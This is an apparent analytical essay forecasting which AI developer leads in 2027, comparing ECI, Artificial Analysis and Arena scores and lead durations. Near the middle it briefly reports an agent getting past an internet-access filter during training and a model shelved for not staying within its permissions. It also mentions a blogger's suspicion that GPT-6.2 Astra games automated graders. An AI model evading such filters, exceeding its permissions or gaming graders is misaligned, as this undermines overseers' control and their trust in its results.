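# Which frontier AI developers may lead in 2027, and how likely it is that one pulls well ahead

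## What it means to lead, and to be well ahead

Frontier AI developers are the companies whose best models score at or near the highest capability measured at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, all build such models or come close. They release new models every few weeks, and which company leads depends on the date and the measure. Forecasts about 2027 estimate which of them will lead and how likely one is to pull well ahead.

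Whether a developer leads, or is well ahead, depends on the measure and threshold chosen. Most of the numbers in use come from three public rankings. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one score for each model. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, is also a composite benchmark score. Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

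### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy to separate the strong models of 2026, which may all score nearly full marks, and few models have taken all the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, addresses both problems by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Google DeepMind, one of the companies that the index ranks, funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers collaborated on it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent Epoch product.

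Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes: 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models clearly only when their capabilities fall within a narrow range around its difficulty.

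Epoch estimates all these numbers together using only benchmark results, not release dates, companies or computing power. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

A model gets a high ECI by doing well on hard benchmarks in many fields. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good at its speciality. The overall score can also hide which model leads in a particular field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

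Every score except those of the two anchor models comes with a 90% interval, and near the top these intervals are wide compared with the gaps between models. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), which is weak evidence that Fable 5 was the more capable model. Checking whether the intervals overlap is not enough to judge that difference, because both scores are measured from the same two anchors and so share some error that cancels in the difference between them. The better test is to re-estimate the whole index many times on resampled data and count how often each model scores higher.

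It is also unclear how much a point means. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, just as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increment as one from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, and it's a reason to prefer months to points. One outside reference is the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of that horizon. If that still holds, a 7-point advantage means tasks about 2.6 times as long.

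### The Artificial Analysis index and Arena

Artificial Analysis uses far fewer tests. Version 5.0 of its index combines nine, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line), FrontierCode 2.0 and a hard subset of CritPt (research-level physics). A model therefore gains most from being good at the kinds of work those nine tests cover. The firm also changes the tests, so scores can't be compared reliably over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at its launch in June. By 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model at 62 and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 66. In November the next version, Fable 5.2, took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 may be weaker than Fable 5.1, but a change in the tests is a much more likely explanation for its lower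 score.

Arena rates models by user votes rather than against an answer key. A user types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the user votes for the better reply. A statistical model turns many such votes into Elo-type ratings, in which the difference between two ratings corresponds to a chance of winning. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time. This gives Arena ratings a clearer meaning than ECI points, but they measure only success at winning votes. A model does well when people like its answers on reading them. Errors that voters can't spot do little to lower its rating, and the format doesn't suit tasks that take hours. Epoch leaves Elo-style leaderboards out of the ECI because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so the two measures have little in common and may well show different leaders.

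### What the rankings leave out

None of the three scores includes cost. Artificial Analysis charts cost separately, and found that Fable 5.1, which took first place, cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. A buyer with a fixed budget might rank the models differently.

Reliability in ordinary work is a larger omission. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. A benchmark index ranks models against each other, so a model can rank first without being reliable at ordinary work.

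A model's ranking can also depend on whether refusals count as a lack of capability, which is a matter of definition. Anthropic's newer models decline some requests for safety reasons, and an older Claude model answers instead. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, these substitutes wrote about 4% of the output. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the substitute's answers counted, but dropped significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures.

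Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so their most important omission for 2027 is probably unreleased work. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Companies also restrict access to some models they do release. Anthropic explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A company could therefore be far ahead internally while public scores stay close, or look far ahead only because a rival is holding a model back.

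### From points to months

The leading model is the one with the top score on a given measure, and the leading firm is the company that owns it. A spell is an unbroken period during which one firm holds the top score, even if its leading model changes. For example, OpenAI took the top ECI score four times in a row between December 2025 and April 2026, each time with a model that beat its own predecessor. The whole run counts as one spell.

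The gap is the difference in points between the leading firm's best model and the best model from any *other* firm. On the Artificial Analysis index of 1 September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led with 66 points, followed by two other Anthropic models with 63 and 62. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 came next with 61 each. Anthropic's gap was therefore 5 points, even though the second-best model was only 3 points behind Fable 5.1.

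To say what a gap is worth, divide it by the speed at which the frontier moves:

months ahead = 12 × gap in points ÷ frontier points per year

Epoch's September analysis puts the ECI frontier at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. At that speed 7 points are six months. A firm counts as well ahead when its gap is worth at least six months of frontier progress, so on the ECI the bar now stands at about 7 points. (Six months is a convention. Nothing special happens at that distance.)

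The result depends heavily on which yearly rate is used as the divisor. For models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the same analysis gives only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI split the record by date instead and found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

| Stretch of the frontier | Points per year | Worth of a 7-point gap | Points that make six months |
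|---|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning training | 6 | 14 months | 3 |
| All models before April 2024 | 8 (90% interval 6–11) | 10.5 months | 4 |
| All models after April 2024 | 15 (13–18) | 5.6 months | 7.5 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 6 months | 7 |

A 7-point gap thus equaled about a year of progress in 2023 and equals half a year now. If AI-led research speeds up frontier progress in 2027, the same gap will represent even less time. The formula also holds only if followers improve at the frontier's average speed, which a firm short of chips may not manage.

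Errors in the scores carry over into the estimated lead in months. Epoch refits the index as new results arrive and describes the resulting shifts as slight, but near the frontier they can be large enough to matter. In the data behind its study of open-weight models, which runs to late May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the September data, the gap between the same two models was 7.1 points, though neither company had done anything to change it. At 14 points a year, that increases the lead from about two months to six.

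### Why the gap and the lag can disagree

A lag is the time a follower needs to reach a score the leader has already reached. It often differs from the gap in scores converted into months. In Epoch's study of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of 8 ECI points between January and late May 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That gap converts to nearly seven months, but Epoch reports an average lag of four months.

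Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch re-estimates the index on resampled data and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the paired samples. This test is generous because a model can pass it while probably still being weaker. When Epoch instead requires a strictly higher central estimate, the average lag grows to six months.

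The rest may come from progress arriving in jumps. Suppose two firms are level and one releases a model that is 7 points better. The next day, the gap equals six months of progress at the average speed, but the look-back lag is only one day, because the firms were level until the release. If neither firm releases anything for the next three months, the gap stays at 7 points while the lag grows to three months. The converted gap is in effect a forecast of how long the follower will need to catch up at the average speed, whereas the look-back lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level.

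### Four ways to pull well ahead

Even with a measure and a threshold in hand, "one firm pulls well ahead in 2027" can refer to four different events:

- One firm is at least six months ahead on a stated day, such as 31 December 2027.
- One firm is at least six months ahead at some time during the year, if only for a week.
- One firm stays at least six months ahead for six months running.
- One firm gets so far ahead that its rivals cannot recover.

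The probability of a large gap differs, possibly by a lot, depending on whether the gap must exist at some time in the year, on a given day, or for six months running. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-month gap opens in one year out of four and a rival closes it after two months. The chance of seeing such a gap at some time in the year is then 25%, but the chance of seeing it on a random day is about 4%, and the chance that it lasts six months is zero. Someone who reads the 25% as a forecast for New Year's Eve is off by a factor of six. Measurement error inflates the "at some time" probability most, because a single overrated model or refit can push the estimated gap over the threshold.

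A leaderboard can't show at the time whether a lead is unrecoverable. A firm that is a year ahead on the ECI might lose its whole advantage when a rival releases its next model, while a firm that is only two points ahead in public might have an advantage in chips or automated research that nobody can match. A probability for an unrecoverable lead therefore has to rest on an argument about what would stop rivals from catching up, and a forecast for any of the other three events can't be used in its place.

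For those three, a reasonable starting point is the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Deciding which cases are comparable is hard. A count of 7-point gaps since 2023 would mix gaps worth more than a year of progress with gaps worth six months, so each gap should be converted to months using the rate of progress at the time.

The hazard rate is the chance per month that the current leader is displaced, given that it has led until then. At a constant 20% a month (again an invented figure), a leader has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of still being in front after six months, and the average time in first place is five months. The hazard rate doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is, and a firm can hold first place all year by a single point. Assuming a constant rate is also a simplification, because a leader is presumably safer in the week after its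 own release than in the week when a rival's next flagship is due.

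## Where the developers stand in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index, Google leads Arena, and OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly tied for first on the ECI. All three results depend on models that came out within ten days of each other in November.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. On 10 November Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available, after previewing it to cyber defenders in late October. Google calls it its most capable reasoning model. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November and charges about a ninth as much for its output as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for output from their top models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. A day later Google added Gemini 4 Neon, which it describes as close to Carbon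 in quality but faster. TecAdmin (2026), a technology site, collected these dates and prices from the companies' pages.

### The standings on the three measures

Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the new Astra scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts it ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59). The article also puts GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 57, so the new Astra must score about 62. Neon came out the next day and scores 61 by Google's figures, making it third overall and Google's best model on the index, one point above Carbon.

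Arena ranks Google's models in the opposite order. On its text leaderboard of 24 November, Carbon scored 1,539, Argon (a Gemini 4 model from October) 1,528 and Neon 1,523, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Google held the first three places, so every other company's best model scored 1,523 or lower.

Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* on 26 November that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at an ECI score of about 174. Hong, writing for Epoch itself, confirms that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but the score comes only from Parekh. For the other developers, the most recent scores are in Epoch AI's September data. The last column of the table shows each developer's best model in those data released by 2 August, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came later.

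| Developer | Artificial Analysis, 18 November | Arena text, 24 November | ECI, late November | ECI, September data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2: 65 | 1,523 or lower | Fable 5.2: about 174 | Fable 5: 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: about 62 | 1,523 or lower | GPT-6.2 Astra: about 174 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon: 61 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,539 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 154.6 |
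| Moonshot | 61 or lower | 1,523 or lower | – | Kimi K3: 157.3 |
| Alibaba | 61 or lower | 1,523 or lower | – | Qwen 3.8 Max: 156.4 |
| DeepSeek | 61 or lower | 1,523 or lower | – | V4 Flash 0731: 154.4 |
| Meta | 61 or lower | 1,523 or lower | – | Muse Spark 1.1: 154.3 |
| xAI | 61 or lower | 1,523 or lower | – | Grok 4.5: 153.9 |
| Z.ai | 61 or lower | 1,523 or lower | – | GLM-5.2: 152.0 |

("61 or lower" and "1,523 or lower" are upper limits. They follow from Neon's third place on each ranking, and the true scores may be far below them.)

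Subtracting a number in the last column from one in the column before it would be a mistake, because Epoch re-estimates all scores as results come in. It also changed its statistical method in 2026, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) explains. In September Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and its successor scored 174, a rise of 8 points in about eleven weeks. The usual rate of 14 points a year would give about 3. OpenAI and Anthropic may both have sped up, but some of the 8 points could come from the re-estimates and the new method, and we can't tell how many without a full table from the same date.

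The new method should help with the tie at the top. A Bayesian model estimates a range of plausible values for all the scores together, so it can give the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. That probability is not yet available for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are tied at about 174, so either could have a small lead. Rounding alone could hide a difference of most of a point, which is nearly a month of progress.

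### How large the leads are

None of these leads comes close to six months, as far as they can be converted into time. The reported gap is zero on the ECI and 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The tests behind that index keep changing, so it has no long-run yearly rate for converting points into time, but OpenAI's recent pace allows a rough estimate. OpenAI gained 5 points on the current version between GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and at that rate 3 points take about six weeks.

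Even that 3-point lead depends on how much effort the model spends on reasoning before it answers, which developers let users choose. Fable 5.2 scores 65 only at the maximum setting. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it scores 62 at "xhigh", one setting lower, which eliminates the lead. The maximum is the fair setting for comparing the most capable models available, but a lower one is probably fairer for comparing the models most customers will run.

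The version of the index matters at least as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 66, then eight days later, using a revised set of tests, listed it at 53, level with the new GPT-6 Astra. On November's version, the unchanged GPT-6 Astra scores about 57.

Google leads every other company on Arena by at least 16 points, and by more if another company's best model rates below 1,523. On the usual Elo scale, a 16-point lead means that voters prefer Carbon's answer about 52% of the time. With enough votes, that is enough to rank first, but few users would notice the difference. The lead also can't be converted into months, because there is no agreed number of Arena points per year of frontier progress.

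The measures were already split on 8 October, before Carbon, Neon, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra was generally available. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) listed Anthropic first on Artificial Analysis and Google first on Arena. If noise or lucky release dates had caused the split, it would probably have changed within two months. More likely, Google's models are somewhat better at writing answers that people like, and Anthropic's are somewhat better at long tasks with a checkable result. The results for Carbon and Neon fit this explanation, because the two models come from the same company, with the same training resources, but their order is reversed between the two rankings.

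Below the top three in the September data, the best models from DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Google all scored between 153.9 and 154.6, a spread much smaller than the uncertainty of any one score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max ranked between those four and the top three. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, or between four and five months at the current rate. The real gap may be larger, because Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, including Kimi K3, tune more aggressively for benchmarks.

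Google's best model on the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated from February and trailed Fable 5 by 7.9 points, or almost seven months. Without OpenAI and the Chinese companies, Anthropic would have counted as well ahead. By late November, Google was 4 points behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis and ahead on Arena. The measures differ, so this doesn't prove that Google closed a seven-month gap in one autumn, and Gemini 4's ECI score could still be disappointing. But the newer results suggest that an old flagship is a poor guide to what a company with large resources can release next.

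### Who leads at what

When Lee broke down the ECI by subject in September, OpenAI led in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering. The November tests show a similar division. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks that a model carries out with software tools), on a test of building interactive 3D scenes, and on a research preview that measures how well models can plan and act for robots. But in the firm's separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor.

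Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict from different evidence in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark, which the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published in November, has 206 tasks built with 14 specialised data suppliers. It covers only fields where the authors expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The authors call Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive" and consider Neon a large improvement but overrated.

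OpenAI leads on this fourth broad measure, while Anthropic leads on Artificial Analysis and Google leads on Arena. The choice of fields explains a good part of the difference. Only one of this benchmark's eleven categories is software, so being weak at coding lowers a model's score only a little. Fable 5.2 would very likely have come first if most of the tasks had been coding.

OpenAI's clearest advantage is price. Its models make up most of Artificial Analysis's cost frontier, which means that at most levels of spending per task, no rival offers a higher score. Anthropic and Meta have the only other models on the frontier. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, only weeks after Astra tied for first place. Cheaper reasoning also affects capability, because a company can do more work of the same quality for the same money, both in its own research and for customers.

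The blogger thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user wanted. No index measures this weakness. He read users' reactions as mostly negative, and he suspects that the model is good at producing what an automated grader will reward. One blogger's survey of reactions is weak evidence, but if he is right about the graders, benchmark scores would overstate this model, and the tie on the ECI would hide a difference in ordinary usefulness. Artificial Analysis found a different weakness that also suggests the model is less useful than its scores imply. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% on the firm's test of factual knowledge. That rate tracks how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

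The companies' own comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each company chooses the tests, the settings and the rival. OpenAI's launch material had GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the details. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model stepped in. Counting those nine as failures would lower Fable's score by about 7% of its value, while counting the fallback model's answers could raise or lower it. OpenAI also ran Astra one notch below maximum effort and Fable at the maximum, which makes Astra's lead in quality more impressive but exaggerates its cost advantage.

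Anthropic's comparisons with rival models were soon out of date. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists them. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Carbon 61.2%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%. Anthropic scored 51.4% on a test of business workflows, behind Carbon's 53.9%. Eight days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, and the new model took first place on Terminal-Bench-Science in Artificial Analysis' own runs.

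### Two commentators and two different "two-horse races"

The three companies are so close that commentators disagree about who is in the race. Benaich called it a three-lab race in October. On 26 November, Parekh wrote of a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic (2026) used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, published in *Fortune* on 4 December.

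Parekh compares where two companies stand now, citing their tie on the ECI as evidence about their models. Pejic forecasts who will be able to afford to develop frontier models and does not compare current ones. He thinks the restrained market response to Anthropic's listing leaves OpenAI to choose between staying private and selling shares at a lower valuation than before, while Google can fund its models from its other businesses and makes its own chips.

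Neither pair accurately describes December 2026. Pejic leaves out the company that is level on the ECI, second on Artificial Analysis and first on GDPx. Parekh leaves out the company that leads Arena and is one point behind OpenAI on Artificial Analysis. Pejic's pair could still prove right for later years, but that depends on money turning into better models fairly directly, which he asserts more than he demonstrates.

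### Models that the rankings can't include

In 2026, each of the two companies at the top of the ECI had a model, closed to outsiders, that was stronger than its public ones. At least once, this made the public ranking badly misleading.

The clearest case of a developer's public models understating its position is from the spring. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March. Among public models, though, OpenAI was ahead. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, has 161.7 points and Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, has 155.9, a difference that converts to a five-month lead for OpenAI. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has 162.5 points. Anthropic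 was able to close the public gap in under seven weeks because its researchers had been working with a much stronger model than the public one all along.

A smaller flaw is that Epoch's data record each model's release date but not any later periods when people couldn't use it. Fable 5 was suspended in June, the month of its release, yet it counts in the data as the frontier model from 9 June onwards without interruption.

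Pauses hurt OpenAI's public position. For two weeks in August, the company stopped the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again in late September because an agent had got past a filter on internet access during training, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, would not come out because it had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The November comparisons therefore all use GPT-6 Astra as GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, while GPT-6.2 Sol follows GPT-6.1 Sol.

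The Artificial Analysis index showed only that OpenAI was falling behind. On 16 November its best model was about 8 points below Fable 5.2 and also behind Carbon. A day later it was 3 points below and in second place. The shelved model's quality is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the 8-point gap came from caution, though some of it probably did. A forecast that extended OpenAI's decline from September to mid-November into 2027 would have treated the effect of a safety decision as a continuing trend.

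Pauses can also slow a company's progress. A company that stops training loses weeks of work, giving rivals time to catch up or move ahead, while one that withholds a finished model keeps what it learned and can use the model internally if its safety rules allow. OpenAI did both within two months, and the two look the same from outside because the company publishes no new score in either case.

Access limits create a third blind spot. PYMNTS reports that the restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. That result doesn't count toward OpenAI's score on a general index. Restrictions also affect tests of the ordinary versions. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework, and says that their safeguards block some legitimate security work, as TecAdmin notes. Cybersecurity tests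 therefore measure the safeguards as well as the models themselves.

Anthropic also entered December with more capable models than it had released. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* summarises a METR report on the company's internal models. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what the report calls "Model 3". The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, and Anthropic was already using a newer "Model 4" internally. thezvi describes Models 3 and 4 as reasonably close in capability. So Anthropic's internal models appear to have been only modestly ahead of its public one in November, unlike in the spring.

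### OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence"

On 22 November, OpenAI also disclosed an internal model that it has not released. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post with a curve that runs from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the unreleased model. Parekh, who describes the post, read the values off its chart.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The test then looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all N tokens:

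loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's chart shows each model's loss, also called log-perplexity, which would be 0 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1. If the chart uses the natural logarithm and counts by token, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of 37%. The corresponding probability is 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.76, and 48% for the unreleased model, which has a loss of about 0.73.

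OpenAI measures this on base models, before later training teaches them particular skills or how to reason at length. Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks become less useful over time, whereas OpenAI has tracked this number in the same way since GPT-3.5 and has seen new abilities appear as it fell. He connects fluent conversation with GPT-3.5's level, gains from step-by-step thinking with GPT-4's, and breakthrough mathematics with values below 0.8. He expects the next set of abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he can't say what they will be. By Parekh's reading of the curve, the number fell about five times as far in 2026 as in the previous three years combined.

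This is good evidence that in November OpenAI had a base model that predicts text better than the one behind its best public product, and that its base models kept improving during the year of the pauses. But OpenAI selected and published this evidence about itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, so an outside check would be useful.

The curve is much weaker evidence of how far ahead the unreleased model is. Comparing Parekh's values with ECI scores shows the difficulty. The first three scores are from Epoch's September data, the fourth from Lee and the fifth from Parekh.

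| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (approximate) | ECI | ECI points gained per 0.01 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 126.2 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.87 | 156.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 161.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 166 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | about 174 | 4 |
| Unreleased model | 0.73 | – | – |

The ECI gain from a drop of 0.01 varies from 1 point to 7.5, so the unreleased model's score cannot be worked out precisely from its position on the curve. Much of the variation arises because, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, which raised benchmark scores enormously but does not lower perplexity, as Pachocki points out. Some of it is error, since misreading a value on the chart by 0.005 would change the last rate a lot. For the remaining drop of 0.03, the lowest rate puts the unreleased model about 3 points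 above GPT-6.2 Astra, or under three months of progress, and the highest puts it about 22 points above, or more than a year and a half. The threshold for being well ahead is 7 points, which lies between these estimates, so the curve does not show whether OpenAI would reach it by releasing the model, even assuming no rival improved.

Perplexity is no use for ranking OpenAI against Anthropic or Google, because each company measures it on its own collection of text, and some text is easier to predict. Computer code, for example, is repetitive, so the same model has a lower loss on a test set with more code. Companies also split text into tokens differently. A model that uses shorter tokens makes more predictions per sentence, many of them easy, which lowers its average loss per token without making it more capable. A fair comparison would need one collection of text that no company had trained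 on, a score per character instead of per token, and access to every company's base models. Even then it would leave out what later training adds, which on the evidence of GPT-5.3 Codex can be worth more than several generations of base models.

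## How long leads have lasted since 2023

Narrow leads and ties have been normal since early 2024, but in the year before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 stood alone at the top. Epoch AI measured how long each model held the top ECI score (*The Epoch Brief*, 8 July 2026). GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

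Epoch lists every model that scored higher on release than all earlier ones, then counts the days from each one's release to the next. Any increase, however small, counts as a change at the top. The counts also depend on release dates, which Epoch sometimes revises. In its September data, Epoch dates Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, six days later than in the July study, which lengthens o1's time at the top from 98 to 104 days.

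In Epoch's September data, the top model changed 17 times up to June 2026. First place passed from one company to another in nine of those changes, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, which is true of models but not of companies.

### The record by company

The table lists each firm's spells in first place, using Epoch AI's September data. The last spell ends on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee scored that model above Claude Fable 5.1.

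| Leading firm | Its leading models | First day | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
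| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |

A developer's median spell in the lead is 85 days, compared with about 49 for a single model. OpenAI led on 1,020 of the 1,269 days, or 80% of the time, Anthropic on 17% and Google on 3%. GPT-4's lead of about a year accounts for only part of OpenAI's share, since OpenAI still led on 73% of days from 29 February 2024 onwards.

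Individual models lost first place quickly, but OpenAI kept regaining it. Each of the five spells in first place by Anthropic or Google ended with an OpenAI release. OpenAI's median spell lasted 200 days and its rivals' lasted 40. If you pair every OpenAI spell with every rival spell, OpenAI's is longer in 23 of the 25 pairs. If the company made no difference to the length of a spell, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time.

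This matters for the hazard rate, the monthly chance that the leader loses its place. Ten spells in the lead ended in just under 42 months, which gives a rate of about 21% a month. But the rate was about 14% when OpenAI led and 46% when a rival did. Applying the 21% rate to every leader would therefore have overstated OpenAI's chance of losing the lead and understated its rivals' chance.

OpenAI's advantage may have shrunk since then. Its next spell in first place began on 3 September. If Parekh's figure of about 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 is right, that spell ended by 9 November, after at most 67 days, and OpenAI's response eight days later brought only a tie for first place.

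Five of OpenAI's leading models are the expensive "Pro" versions that it sells alongside its ordinary models. Excluding them leaves the dates of all ten spells unchanged, because an ordinary OpenAI model was also ahead of every rival at each point. The Pro versions do widen the gaps, in one case by a lot.

### How far ahead the leader was

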